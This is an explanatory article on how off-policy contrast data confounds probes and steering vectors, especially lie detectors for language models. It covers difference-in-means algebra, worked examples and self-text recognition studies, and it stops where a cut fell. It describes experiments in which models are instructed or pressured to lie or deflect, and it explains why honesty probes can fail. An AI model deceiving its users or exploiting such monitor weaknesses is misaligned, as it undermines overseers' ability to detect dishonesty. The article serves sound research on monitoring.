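# Off-policy contrast data as a confound in probes and steering vectors

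## What are probes and steering vectors, and when is their contrast data off-policy?

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal state whether some property, such as honesty, is present. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to that state while the model generates text, to make its output show more or less of the property. Both usually come from contrast data, which consists of two sets of example texts, one with the property and one without. Researchers run the model over both sets and look for the direction in which its internal states differ.

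This procedure picks up any difference between the sets. If a chatbot wrote the honest examples and a novelist wrote the dishonest ones, a probe could score perfectly by distinguishing the chatbot's prose from the novelist's. A property that varies with the concept in this way is a confound. One suspected cause of confounds is off-policy text, which is text that the target model (the model under study) did not produce.

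### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to each token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h. The model uses the last token's activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

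Layers compute the activation at each token using only that token and the ones before it. The activation at the word "Paris" will therefore differ depending on whether it follows an instruction to lie or to be truthful.

The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. A researcher can also feed in a finished text from any source, and the model computes an activation at every position exactly as it would for its own words, but its predictions go unused. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. Chat models divide the text into a system prompt of standing instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn. Text that a researcher places in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, is called a prefill.

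### From two averages to a probe or a steering vector

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, or averages over all the tokens of an answer. Then comes one subtraction, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

A linear probe turns a direction into a prediction. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

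p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w can be the difference in means, or logistic regression can fit w and b to the labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the two methods were about equally accurate at separating true statements from false ones, but the difference in means had more causal influence on the model's output.

Steering uses the direction to change activations rather than read them. During generation, h becomes h + αv at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built v from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Their name for the method,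 contrastive activation addition, is still used.

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the approach depends on the two sets differing only in the target concept, so that the subtraction isolates that concept's direction. In practice, the sets often also differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and framing, and the direction may encode any of these.

### On-policy and off-policy text

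A model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is its rule for choosing the next token given the text so far. Text is on-policy when the target model, the one researchers are trying to interpret, sampled it in the same context in which the model now reads it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) defines on-policy data as generations from the target model, which is nearly right but leaves out the prompt.

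An experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) shows why the definition of off-policy should include the context. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B and two other models factual questions under a neutral system prompt and again under a persona prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Under the neutral prompt, the model answers that the Earth is a globe. The researchers then placed this true answer in the assistant's turn under the flat-earther prompt, a set-up they call shared-persona prefill. The model wrote every word of the answer, but under the new prompt the answer is less likely than the persona's false one, so it is off-policy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) used a wider range of prompts. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write text under each of eight personas and then read that text under each of them.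 The model's next-token predictions were most confident when it read text under the same persona that had written it.

A model's activations depend only on the input tokens. If a person answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, the activations are the same as if the model had written "Paris" itself. A text's provenance, meaning who or what produced it and under which prompt, can therefore affect the activations only through traces in the text, such as its style, its length, and the probability the model assigns to it. Long free-form answers contain many more of these traces than short answers do.

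Researchers have good reasons to use off-policy text anyway. It is easy to get. The *Dialz* toolkit (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), for example, loads contrast sets from earlier studies with one command. Researchers can also control it tightly, for instance by writing two sentences that differ in a single word. And some behaviours rarely appear in a model's own outputs. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that successful safety training makes dishonest and harmful outputs scarce, even though detectors need examples of them.

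Off-policy data is also easier to label. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts in which any falsehood contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript. No one has to find out what each model believes, so one dataset can serve many models. Almost none of the models they probed had written any of it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, needed more work to label on-policy lies. They asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, asked again under pressure, and then had GPT-5 review the contradictions, which changed about a quarter of the labels. They had hypothesized that detectors learn the wrong features from off-policy lies, but the detectors they fine-tuned on on-policy lies still transferred poorly to unfamiliar kinds of lying, so off-policy data isn't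 the only possible cause of failure. It also doesn't always cause failure, since Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, trained mostly on off-policy data, worked well on transcripts that agents had produced themselves.

### Five ways to build an honesty contrast

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for honesty and starts from the question "What is the capital of France?" An honest answer names Paris, and a dishonest one might name Berlin. There are at least five ways to get such pairs of answers, and each introduces some difference besides honesty.

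The target model can write both answers itself, under opposing system prompts. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did this with 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The same model writes both answers, and each is natural under its own prompt. But the answers still differ in wording as well as instruction, since a deflection and a confession rarely match in length or tone. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in several earlier training sets the system prompt alone predicts the label. A probe can then succeed by detecting the instruction to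 lie, whether or not the model goes on to lie.

Another model or a person can write both answers. Marks and Tegmark used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." and read the activation at the full stop. In *VSPO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites a smaller model's responses towards two opposite ends of a property, and the same method would work for honesty. Pairs written this way don't need opposed instructions, and one author's habits appear on both sides. It is harder to make both sides equally likely under the model being studied. For LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of the city sentences correlated with their log probability at 0.85 (1 would be a perfect correlation). When "not" was added, the correlation became −0.63, because the model still finds France the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction from the plain city sentences could therefore represent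 either truth or probable text, and the researcher cannot determine which from those sentences alone.

The two sides of the contrast can also come from different authors. This happens easily with honesty, because the target model readily gives honest answers but the lies have to come from another source. Any difference between the authors, such as vocabulary, length, formatting, or how expected each token is, then also separates the labels. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) compute this kind of difference on purpose. For each prompt, they take the model's own answer and a reference answer from a dataset or a teacher model, average the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtract. They call the result "by definition, the off-policy gap" and add it to the activations during training to make the reference text less foreign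 to the model. Subtracting lies from another source from the model's own honest answers also captures such a gap, mixed with honesty. Sometimes the author is part of the concept, as when *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) contrasts a user's own writing with the model's generations to capture that user's style. Even there, the vector may also capture how human text in general differs from the model's.

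A fourth possibility is to keep the text fixed and change only the instruction above it. This design goes back to *Representation Engineering* (2023), which collects activations at each token of the same response under an experimental prompt and a reference prompt. For honesty, the response is a true scientific statement, placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. Wording, length and author are identical, but the two cases still differ in whether the text follows the instruction. The data also contains no lies. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reads the last token before any response begins, using prefixes that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. This removes the question of who wrote the response, but the direction comes from a point before the model has asserted anything.

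Multiple-choice contrast pairs differ only in the answer letter. The question lists an honest and a dishonest option as (A) and (B), one copy of the prompt ends in "A" and the other in "B", and the researcher reads the activation at that letter. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors for sycophancy, hallucination, refusal and four other behaviours this way. They found that activations always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour, which makes the letter a confound. It averages out of the difference only if the honest option is A as often as B. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found, in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, multiple-choice directions that followed the answer's identifier instead of its meaning. Yes/no answers carry the same risk. Hollinsworth and colleagues address it by appending a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to honest and deceptive replies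 and supplying both "Yes" and "No" each time, so that each word is sometimes true and sometimes false.

The choice of prompt format affects the resulting vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, they produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

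### Three separate problems

Complaints about "off-policy data" often run together three faults that can occur independently.

In the mildest case, the honest and the dishonest examples are both off-policy but come from the same source. Both sets then contain the features that mark the text as foreign to the model, and the subtraction removes the part that is equal in both. The result may still not transfer, because the model may represent honesty along one direction in text it reads and along another in text it writes. A probe may also rank answers correctly but have the wrong threshold, if the model's own text shifts all the scores by a constant.

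A difference in source between the two sides is worse, because it correlates with the label and so subtracting one side from the other does not remove it. More examples only give a more precise estimate of a direction that mixes the concept with the source. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by generating off-policy rows even in the part of their dataset where models had told lies of their own, so that a probe could not use "on-policyness" as a shortcut.

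| Contrast | Is the text on-policy? | Do both sides share a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, opposed system prompts | Yes, if each answer stays under its own prompt | Same model, different prompts |
| Answers from another model or a person | No | Yes, if one author wrote both |
| Own answers against foreign answers | On one side only | No |
| Identical text, opposed instructions | On one side at most | Yes |
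| Multiple-choice letters | The researcher supplies both letters; the model would usually pick one | Yes |

The table has no column for token position because a mismatch there can occur in any of the five designs, even when the text is fully on-policy. Researchers read activations at the extraction position to build the direction, then run the probe or add the vector at the application position. Gao and colleagues give the two positions separate symbols but use the same position for both, just before the answer, in their main experiments. Panickssery and colleagues read at the answer letter but add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Deshpande and colleagues read at the final token of an example and add the vector at the newest token in each step of generation. Probes can have the same mismatch. Von Klinski and colleagues tested one built entirely from the words "Yes" and "No"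 after the question "Are you being deceptive?", which its users then run over every token of ordinary responses. Whether such a mismatch does harm is an empirical question.

Fixing one problem can leave another in place or introduce a new one. Suppose a dataset contains honest answers from the target model and lies written by humans, and the researcher computes a steering vector from last-token activations but applies it at every token. Replacing the human lies with lies that the target model tells under a deceptive system prompt removes the difference in authorship. But it also adds an instruction to deceive to only one side of the contrast, and the vector is still applied at token positions it wasn't computed from.

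## What does a direction encode when its two sides differ in more than the concept?

Take the dataset of honest answers from the target model and lies written by people, whose difference in means mixes honesty with authorship and style. Simple algebra gives the proportions, if each property shifts the activation by a fixed vector:

h = b + y·c + z·s + r·t + ε

Here b is a baseline common to all texts. The vector c is the effect of the concept, with y = 1 for an honest answer and y = 0 for a lie. The vector s is the effect of the source, with z = 1 if the target model wrote the text and z = 0 if a person did. The vector t is the effect of one unit of a stylistic property, such as formality, and r is the amount of it in the text. The noise ε covers all other variation between texts and averages to zero.

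Averaging over each class, with bars for averages, gives

μ₊ = b + c + z̄₊·s + r̄₊·t
μ₋ = b + z̄₋·s + r̄₋·t

and subtracting one from the other gives

v = c + (z̄₊ − z̄₋)·s + (r̄₊ − r̄₋)·t

The baseline cancels out, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. Every other property contributes to v in proportion to how much its average differs between the two sides.

Researchers can try to make those brackets zero by designing the contrast carefully. To steer a model from the word "treasury" to the word "bank", Wang and colleagues give it two lists of clues. Both contain "money" and "finance", but one adds clues such as "teller" and the other adds clues such as "bonds". The shared clues shift both averages in the same direction, so they largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues also discard any pair of lists that differ in length by more than two tokens, which limits how much length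 can contribute to v.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a similar decomposition for image models. It treats an activation as a concept signal plus a distractor, and assumes that the distractor is independent of whether the concept is present. That assumption fails when one author writes a dataset's honest answers and another writes its lies.

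### A worked example

Suppose that the concept and source effects lie at right angles, that c has length 1 and s has length 3, and that the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. Ignore style, and assume enough examples for the noise to average out. With the concept on the horizontal axis and the source on the vertical one, c = (1, 0) and s = (0, 3). The target model wrote all the honest answers and people wrote all the lies, so

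v = c + s = (1, 3)

The cosine between v and c is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the supposed honesty direction is about 72 degrees away from the actual one.

A probe built on v can still look excellent. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random honest answer above a random lie, with 0.5 for guessing. In this example it depends only on D, the distance between the two class averages along v:

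AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On data like its own, D = √10 and the AUROC is about 0.99. If the target model wrote everything, only the concept separates the classes, D falls to 1/√10, and the AUROC falls to 0.59. If people wrote the honest answers and the model told the lies, D is −8/√10 and the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

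The alternative is a crossed design, in which concept and source vary independently. Each source supplies half the honest answers and half the lies, so the source term cancels and v = c.

| Test data | Confounded direction (1, 3) | Direction from a crossed design (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the honest answers, people the lies | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Same source for both classes | 0.59 | 0.76 |
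| People wrote the honest answers, model the lies | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Both sources equally common in both classes | 0.55 | 0.76 |

In this example, 0.76 is the best any linear probe can score without using the source. The rise to 0.99 comes entirely from recognizing the source. A researcher who compares the probes on held-out examples from the confounded dataset will therefore pick the wrong one, because the probe that uses the source scores higher there.

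Confounds can also mislead quality checks on contrast data. Wang and colleagues drop a contrast if a logistic-regression probe can't separate its two sides with an AUROC of at least 0.70. This removes contrasts the model doesn't represent at all, but a confound makes the check easier to pass because the probe can use it to separate the two sides.

Suppose the researcher fixes the probe's threshold halfway between the two training averages and then runs the probe on the target model's own answers. The probe labels 94% of the honest answers as honest, but it also labels 90% of the lies as honest, because the model wrote those too.

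Steering with v has a similar problem, because adding αv to an activation adds αc + αs, which contains three units of source for each unit of concept. This makes the model somewhat more honest but pushes it much harder towards whatever distinguishes its own text from human text. If the model's output breaks down once the total shift reaches a length of 4, the clean direction can add 4 units of honesty before that happens, while the mixed direction can add only about 1.3.

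Real steering vectors contain separable parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired activations from two datasets, subtracted them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set. The vector from unsafe minus safe answers contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Another contrast subtracts activations on general instructions and their responses from activations on biomedical question-and-answer pairs, which they argue cancels generic assistant behaviour. By the algebra above, the subtraction cancels only what is equal on average in both datasets, so any difference in the datasets' style or authorship remains along with the medical content.

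### When a shared source cancels and when it doesn't

If one person writes both the honest answers and the lies, z̄₊ = z̄₋ and the source term vanishes, however large s is.

That leaves v = c only if the effects are additive, which means that honesty shifts the activation by the same vector whoever wrote the text. An interaction term covers the other case, in which the model represents honesty differently in text it only reads:

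h = b + y·c + z·s + y·(1 − z)·k + ε

The vector k is the extra effect of honesty in text from another source. A contrast written entirely by the target model gives v = c, and one written entirely by another source gives v = c + k. The source effect s cancels in both, but k remains in the second because it appears only on the honest side.

How much this matters depends on the angle between c and c + k. If both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, the foreign direction has an AUROC of about 0.64 on the model's own text, compared with 0.76 for a direction built from that text. At 90 degrees, the foreign direction does no better than chance. Collecting more foreign examples or balancing their style won't help.

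There is evidence that models treat some properties this way. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how a model represents its uncertainty about the next token and its surprise at the last one. As each quantity varied, the average activations traced a curve, and the curves for on-policy text and the "base" comparison text lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both quantities are closely tied to prediction, though, and the result doesn't establish that honesty or refusal behaves the same way.

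### A few examples from elsewhere

Contrast data often has a less extreme fault, in which most of a class comes from the intended source and some of it doesn't. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, derive the resulting error in a class average. Let π be the share of examples from the intended source, and let μ_ε be the average shift between the activations of the other examples and the intended ones. Then

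bias of the class mean = (1 − π)·μ_ε

The error in the steering vector is the positive class's bias minus the negative class's. The two biases cancel if both classes have the same share of off-policy examples and those examples are shifted in the same way.

Suppose that in the worked example the researcher wanted the target model to write all the examples, but people wrote a third of the lies. The source effect has length 3, so the bias has length 1, and v = (1, 1). The direction then contains as much source as concept, and its cosine with honesty drops to 0.71.

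Filtering can reduce the error. If a filter keeps a share p of the intended examples and a share q of the others, the bias becomes

(1 − π)·q / (π·p + (1 − π)·q) · μ_ε

If half the examples come from elsewhere and the filter has p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the bias shrinks to about 22% of its former size. In the example above, the same filter reduces outside text from a third of the lies to about 6% and raises the cosine to 0.98.

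The formula assumes that the filter doesn't shift the average activation within either group of examples, but Bodin and colleagues found that their filters did. They ranked examples by membership scores, which estimate whether a model saw a text in training, and kept the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked compliant answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selecting by one of these scores gave an uneven mix of source datasets. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the refusals and 74 of the compliant answers, while CoCoNot supplied 41 of the refusals and 5 of the compliant answers. The resulting vector therefore contrasted datasets as well as behaviours. Its cosine similarity with the vector from the whole pool was 0.65, compared with 0.97 for vectors from random selections of the same size.

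This vector also steered badly. Bodin and colleagues found that it could switch the model between refusing and complying, at some strength, on 49% of prompts, against an average of 94% for the random selections. The uneven mix of datasets doesn't fully explain this. Even within single datasets, the refusals that the score ranked highest lay about 1.5 standard deviations nearer to compliance than the ones it ranked lowest, while the position of the compliant answers barely changed.

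### Why a better classifier can't undo perfect confounding

An obvious response is to replace the difference in means with a method that learns which differences matter. Logistic regression is one candidate. Another is whitening, which divides out the directions in which activations vary a lot within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class.

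Neither method can help if source and label coincide perfectly. Suppose honesty shifts activations by (1, 0) and authorship shifts them by (0, 3) in one case, and the two shifts are swapped in another. If the target model writes every honest answer and people write every lie, both cases produce the same activations with the same labels. Any algorithm must then return the same direction in both cases, so it can't be right in both. The same problem arises with any other property that always accompanies the label, as in lie-detector data where every truthful answer also obeys its instructions.

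Whitening may still change the direction, but only in response to the noise. If the noise is equal in every direction, whitening returns (1, 3) again. If the noise variance were 9 along the source axis and 1 along the concept axis, whitening would give a direction with a cosine of 0.95 with honesty. If those variances were swapped, the cosine would be 0.04. We can't tell from the dataset which case applies.

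Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show the problem and a fix in an image classifier. They trained the vision model DINOv2 to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 pictures in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water. Ordinary training reached only 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. They then placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds, which supplied information the training pictures lacked, and computed the difference in means between backgrounds. Penalizing the classifier for relying on that direction raised the worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

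The estimated direction improves when the source also varies within each class. Suppose the target model wrote 90% of the honest answers and 10% of the lies. The difference in means is then (1, 2.4), with a cosine of 0.38. Mixing sources within each class also raises the variance along the source axis from 1 to 1.81, so whitening shrinks the source component and raises the cosine to 0.60. Some of the source component remains because authorship still helps predict the label, and a method trained to predict the label will use it. A researcher who knows who wrote each text can do better by computing the difference in means between honest answers and lies separately for each source, then averaging the results. This recovers c exactly if the effects are additive.

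Even without a confound, a vector that detects a concept well can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Fel and colleagues call the difference in means a pattern because it gives that direction of movement. They call a probe's weights a filter because the weights tilt away from noisy directions to detect the concept more accurately. The two point the same way if noise is equal in all directions and generally differ otherwise. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives the pattern by predicting activations from labels, whereas a probe predicts labels from activations, and shows that for two classes this again gives the difference in means.

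When Fel and colleagues penalized a bird classifier along the whitened direction, its worst-group accuracy was only about 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose as they moved the direction towards the difference in means, which lay within a wide range of directions that worked well. This may also explain why Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means had greater causal influence.

### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

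A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations. The model uses the property if changing the part of the activation that encodes it changes what the model does. A property can be decodable without being used, and a confounded probe is especially likely to pick up such a property, because who wrote the text may be easy to decode at a layer but have no effect on whether the model lies.

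In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe had found part of what the model uses, along with many features that had less effect on its choice.

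The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

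In a much smaller system, it is possible to know which information a task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder tasks, but removing the probe's depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Depth may still play some part, since further interventions indicated that the attention mechanism uses it to locate the matching bracket. Unchanged accuracy after removing a direction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model does not use the information.

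The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for relations between a concept and its broader category. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions recovered the category and changed the model's word predictions fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, they often recovered the category but had little control over the predictions.

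### Different vectors can steer alike

Steering is a test of use, so a vector that makes a model more honest might seem to have proved itself. But many different vectors can pass the same test. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small changes, the model's output scores respond to steering approximately linearly:

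o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + α·J·v

The matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output score to each number in the activation. If some nonzero vector n has no effect on the output, so that J·n = 0, then adding any multiple of n to a steering vector v doesn't change the result. We then can't determine a unique steering vector from behaviour alone, and statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by about 0.12 standard deviations on average. They also compared each difference in means with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by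 less than 0.27 standard deviations.

These results support a weaker claim than the proof does. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted the next-token scores about as much as the steering vector had (118 against 113 for truthfulness), so the perpendicular vectors did not satisfy J·n = 0. The trait scores came from separate text classifiers and reflected little of that shift. Similar scores from two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

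Even the weaker claim is a problem for confounded contrast data. In the worked example, suppose that only the concept part of an activation affects whether the model lies. The confounded vector (1, 3) and the clean vector (1, 0) then increase honesty equally at the same α, so they get the same score on an evaluation that measures only honesty. An evaluation that also measures the style of the answers, or their coherence at high strengths, might detect the three units of source.

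## Does a model represent its own text differently from text written by others?

In the worked example, authorship was assumed to affect activations three times as much as honesty does. For a real model, researchers have to measure the relative size of the two effects. They have compared how confidently models predict their own text and other text, trained probes to tell the two apart, and asked models who wrote a passage. A chatbot's predictions and activations differ clearly between its own text and human text, but models' answers about who wrote a passage are much less reliable. Wording also changes with the author, so it is hard to show that any of these differences comes from authorship itself.

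### Predictions are more confident on the model's own text

Two quantities describe how well a text fits a model's predictions. Surprise measures how improbable the model found the token that came next, and entropy measures how uncertain the model was beforehand:

S = −ln p(token)
H = −Σ p(x)·ln p(x)

The sum is over all possible next tokens x, and the unit is nats. An entropy of H corresponds to an even choice among eᴴ tokens, so 0 nats means certainty. When a model samples from its own predictions, surprise equals entropy on average. Perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is e raised to the text's average surprise.

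Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models answer open-ended questions such as "How do vaccines work?" and then had each model read all five models' answers. The larger models were more certain about the next token when reading their own answers than when reading another model's. The difference was close to zero at 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. A difference of 0.4 nats means about a third fewer effective choices for the next token. Entropy on off-policy text in general was three to four times as high as on on-policy text.

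The effect depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared published checkpoints of OLMo-3 from successive training stages and saw the self-advantage appear along the way. Two methods were enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns to favour the better of two given answers. They found this surprising because neither method trains the model on text it has just sampled.

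Part of the explanation is that a surprising token makes the model less certain about what follows. The researchers fixed a context, appended tokens ranging from the model's first choice to fairly unlikely ones, and recorded how entropy changed from H to H′. The relative change was roughly linear:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in a chat and on web pages, and for its base model on web pages. The intercept β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token whose surprisal equaled its expected value. A study that compares a chatbot's answers with web text therefore mixes the effect of the chat format with the effect of who wrote the text.

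Llama's activations also represent how surprising the latest token was, and this representation affects the model's next prediction. The researchers sorted activations into bins by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each bin. They then steered the model towards each bin's average by adding half the difference between that average and the overall mean to the activations in layers 0 to 39. Steering towards high-surprise bins raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low-surprise bins lowered it.

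In a similar test, steering the representation of entropy barely changed the model's actual entropy, even though a probe can read it from these activations. Steering towards values across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

### Separate directions for own and foreign answers

As mentioned earlier, Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence that a model represents some properties differently in its own text. For eight quantities related to entropy and surprise, they compared the curves that average activations trace in a base model and a chat model. On web text, the two models' curves pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. On the chat model's own answers, all eight cosines with the base model's curves were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. Most of the curves kept their shape,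 so post-training seems to have moved much the same structure into new directions for on-policy text.

That comparison changes the model, the chat format and the text at once. A control experiment changed only the text, by replacing the assistant's turns with text from another model. The representations of entropy and surprise in the original and replaced turns were still nearly orthogonal. This is an extreme case of the interaction term k from the algebra above.

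The control's replacement text came from a much smaller model, which writes differently and less well, so style and quality changed along with authorship. Answers from an equally capable model would make a fairer comparison.

Another experiment kept the author constant and changed the context. The researchers paired a specific request, such as describing haggis and explaining why it is interesting, with a vague one to think of a food and do the same. They took the first words of the model's answer to the specific request ("Haggis is") and placed them at the start of its answer to each. The continuation had higher entropy after the vague request in all eight topics they tried. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the figure caption, section heading and abstract agree on this one.)

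They attribute the result to the chat model settling on a topic before it writes its first word, which the prefill then contradicts. When they sampled 50 answers to each vague request, the chat model's answers were much more concentrated on a few topics than the base model's. The difference in how much the two requests leave open doesn't alone explain the result, because the base model showed the reverse pattern.

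### Probes find authorship, and so do word counts

Entropy describes a model's predictions. A more direct test of the provenance confound is whether a linear probe can read authorship from activations.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences and compared the results with the published human summaries. They trained a linear classifier on each text's activations, averaged over its tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier separated the model's summaries from the human ones with an AUROC of almost 1.00. Perplexity alone separated them nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.99.

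Then they removed the prompt and gave the model only the summary. The classifier still scored 0.99, while the score for perplexity fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. Without the article, the model assigned its own summaries no higher probability than the human ones. The classifier must therefore have relied on something besides average likelihood.

Style is the obvious candidate, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how well vocabulary alone separates human from model text. One dataset held 300 German chat messages cut to 25 words, some from students and the rest from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Laubrock trained probes on the activations of open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and a classifier on only the words and word pairs in each message. The median probe reached an AUROC of about 0.83, the word classifier about 0.89, and a probe on the average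 input vector, before any layer had processed it, about 0.85. (Laubrock reports d′, which converts to AUROC by the formula in the worked example, with d′ in place of D.) A probe can thus do well on these messages even if the model has no concept of authorship.

The direction that marks AI text also varied by genre. Laubrock's probes for detecting AI-written newspaper articles tended to score human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones, with median AUROCs of about 0.34 to 0.37. Probes for detecting AI-written chats did somewhat better on the newspaper articles, at 0.60 to 0.73. Features that mark AI text in one genre can mark human text in another, so a researcher can't measure the source effect s on news and expect to subtract it from chats.

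Laubrock's open-weight models wrote none of these texts, so the study concerns AI text in general. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, compared a model's own text with text from people and other models. For each source, they found the main directions among the last-token activations at the final layer. They assigned each new text to the source whose directions captured more of its activation, then edited the activation so that the model's answer would match that source.

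With this procedure, Qwen3-8B identified authorship correctly for 99.5% of texts when the alternative was human writing. Its accuracy was 94% against ChatGPT, 74% against a DeepSeek model and 66% against Llama. Without the procedure, Qwen was right less than half the time in every comparison. Llama-3.1-8B's own text was harder to separate, and accuracy with the procedure never exceeded 76%. For Qwen at least, activations distinguish the model's own text from human writing much better than from text by other open-weight chatbots.

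Laubrock found the same gap between activations and answers. The probes separated the two classes well, but when Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a text, many did no better than chance, and several rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in that dataset used more verbs. Post-training made the answers worse on average. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own.

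Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship questions about news to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became reversed on the chats. The answers followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news in the base model. The model had learned which features make a text look like AI-written news, and it relied on them in chat messages, where they pointed to the opposite answer.

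### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a vector that changes whether the model says it wrote a text. This early and influential result seemed to show something more specific than style.

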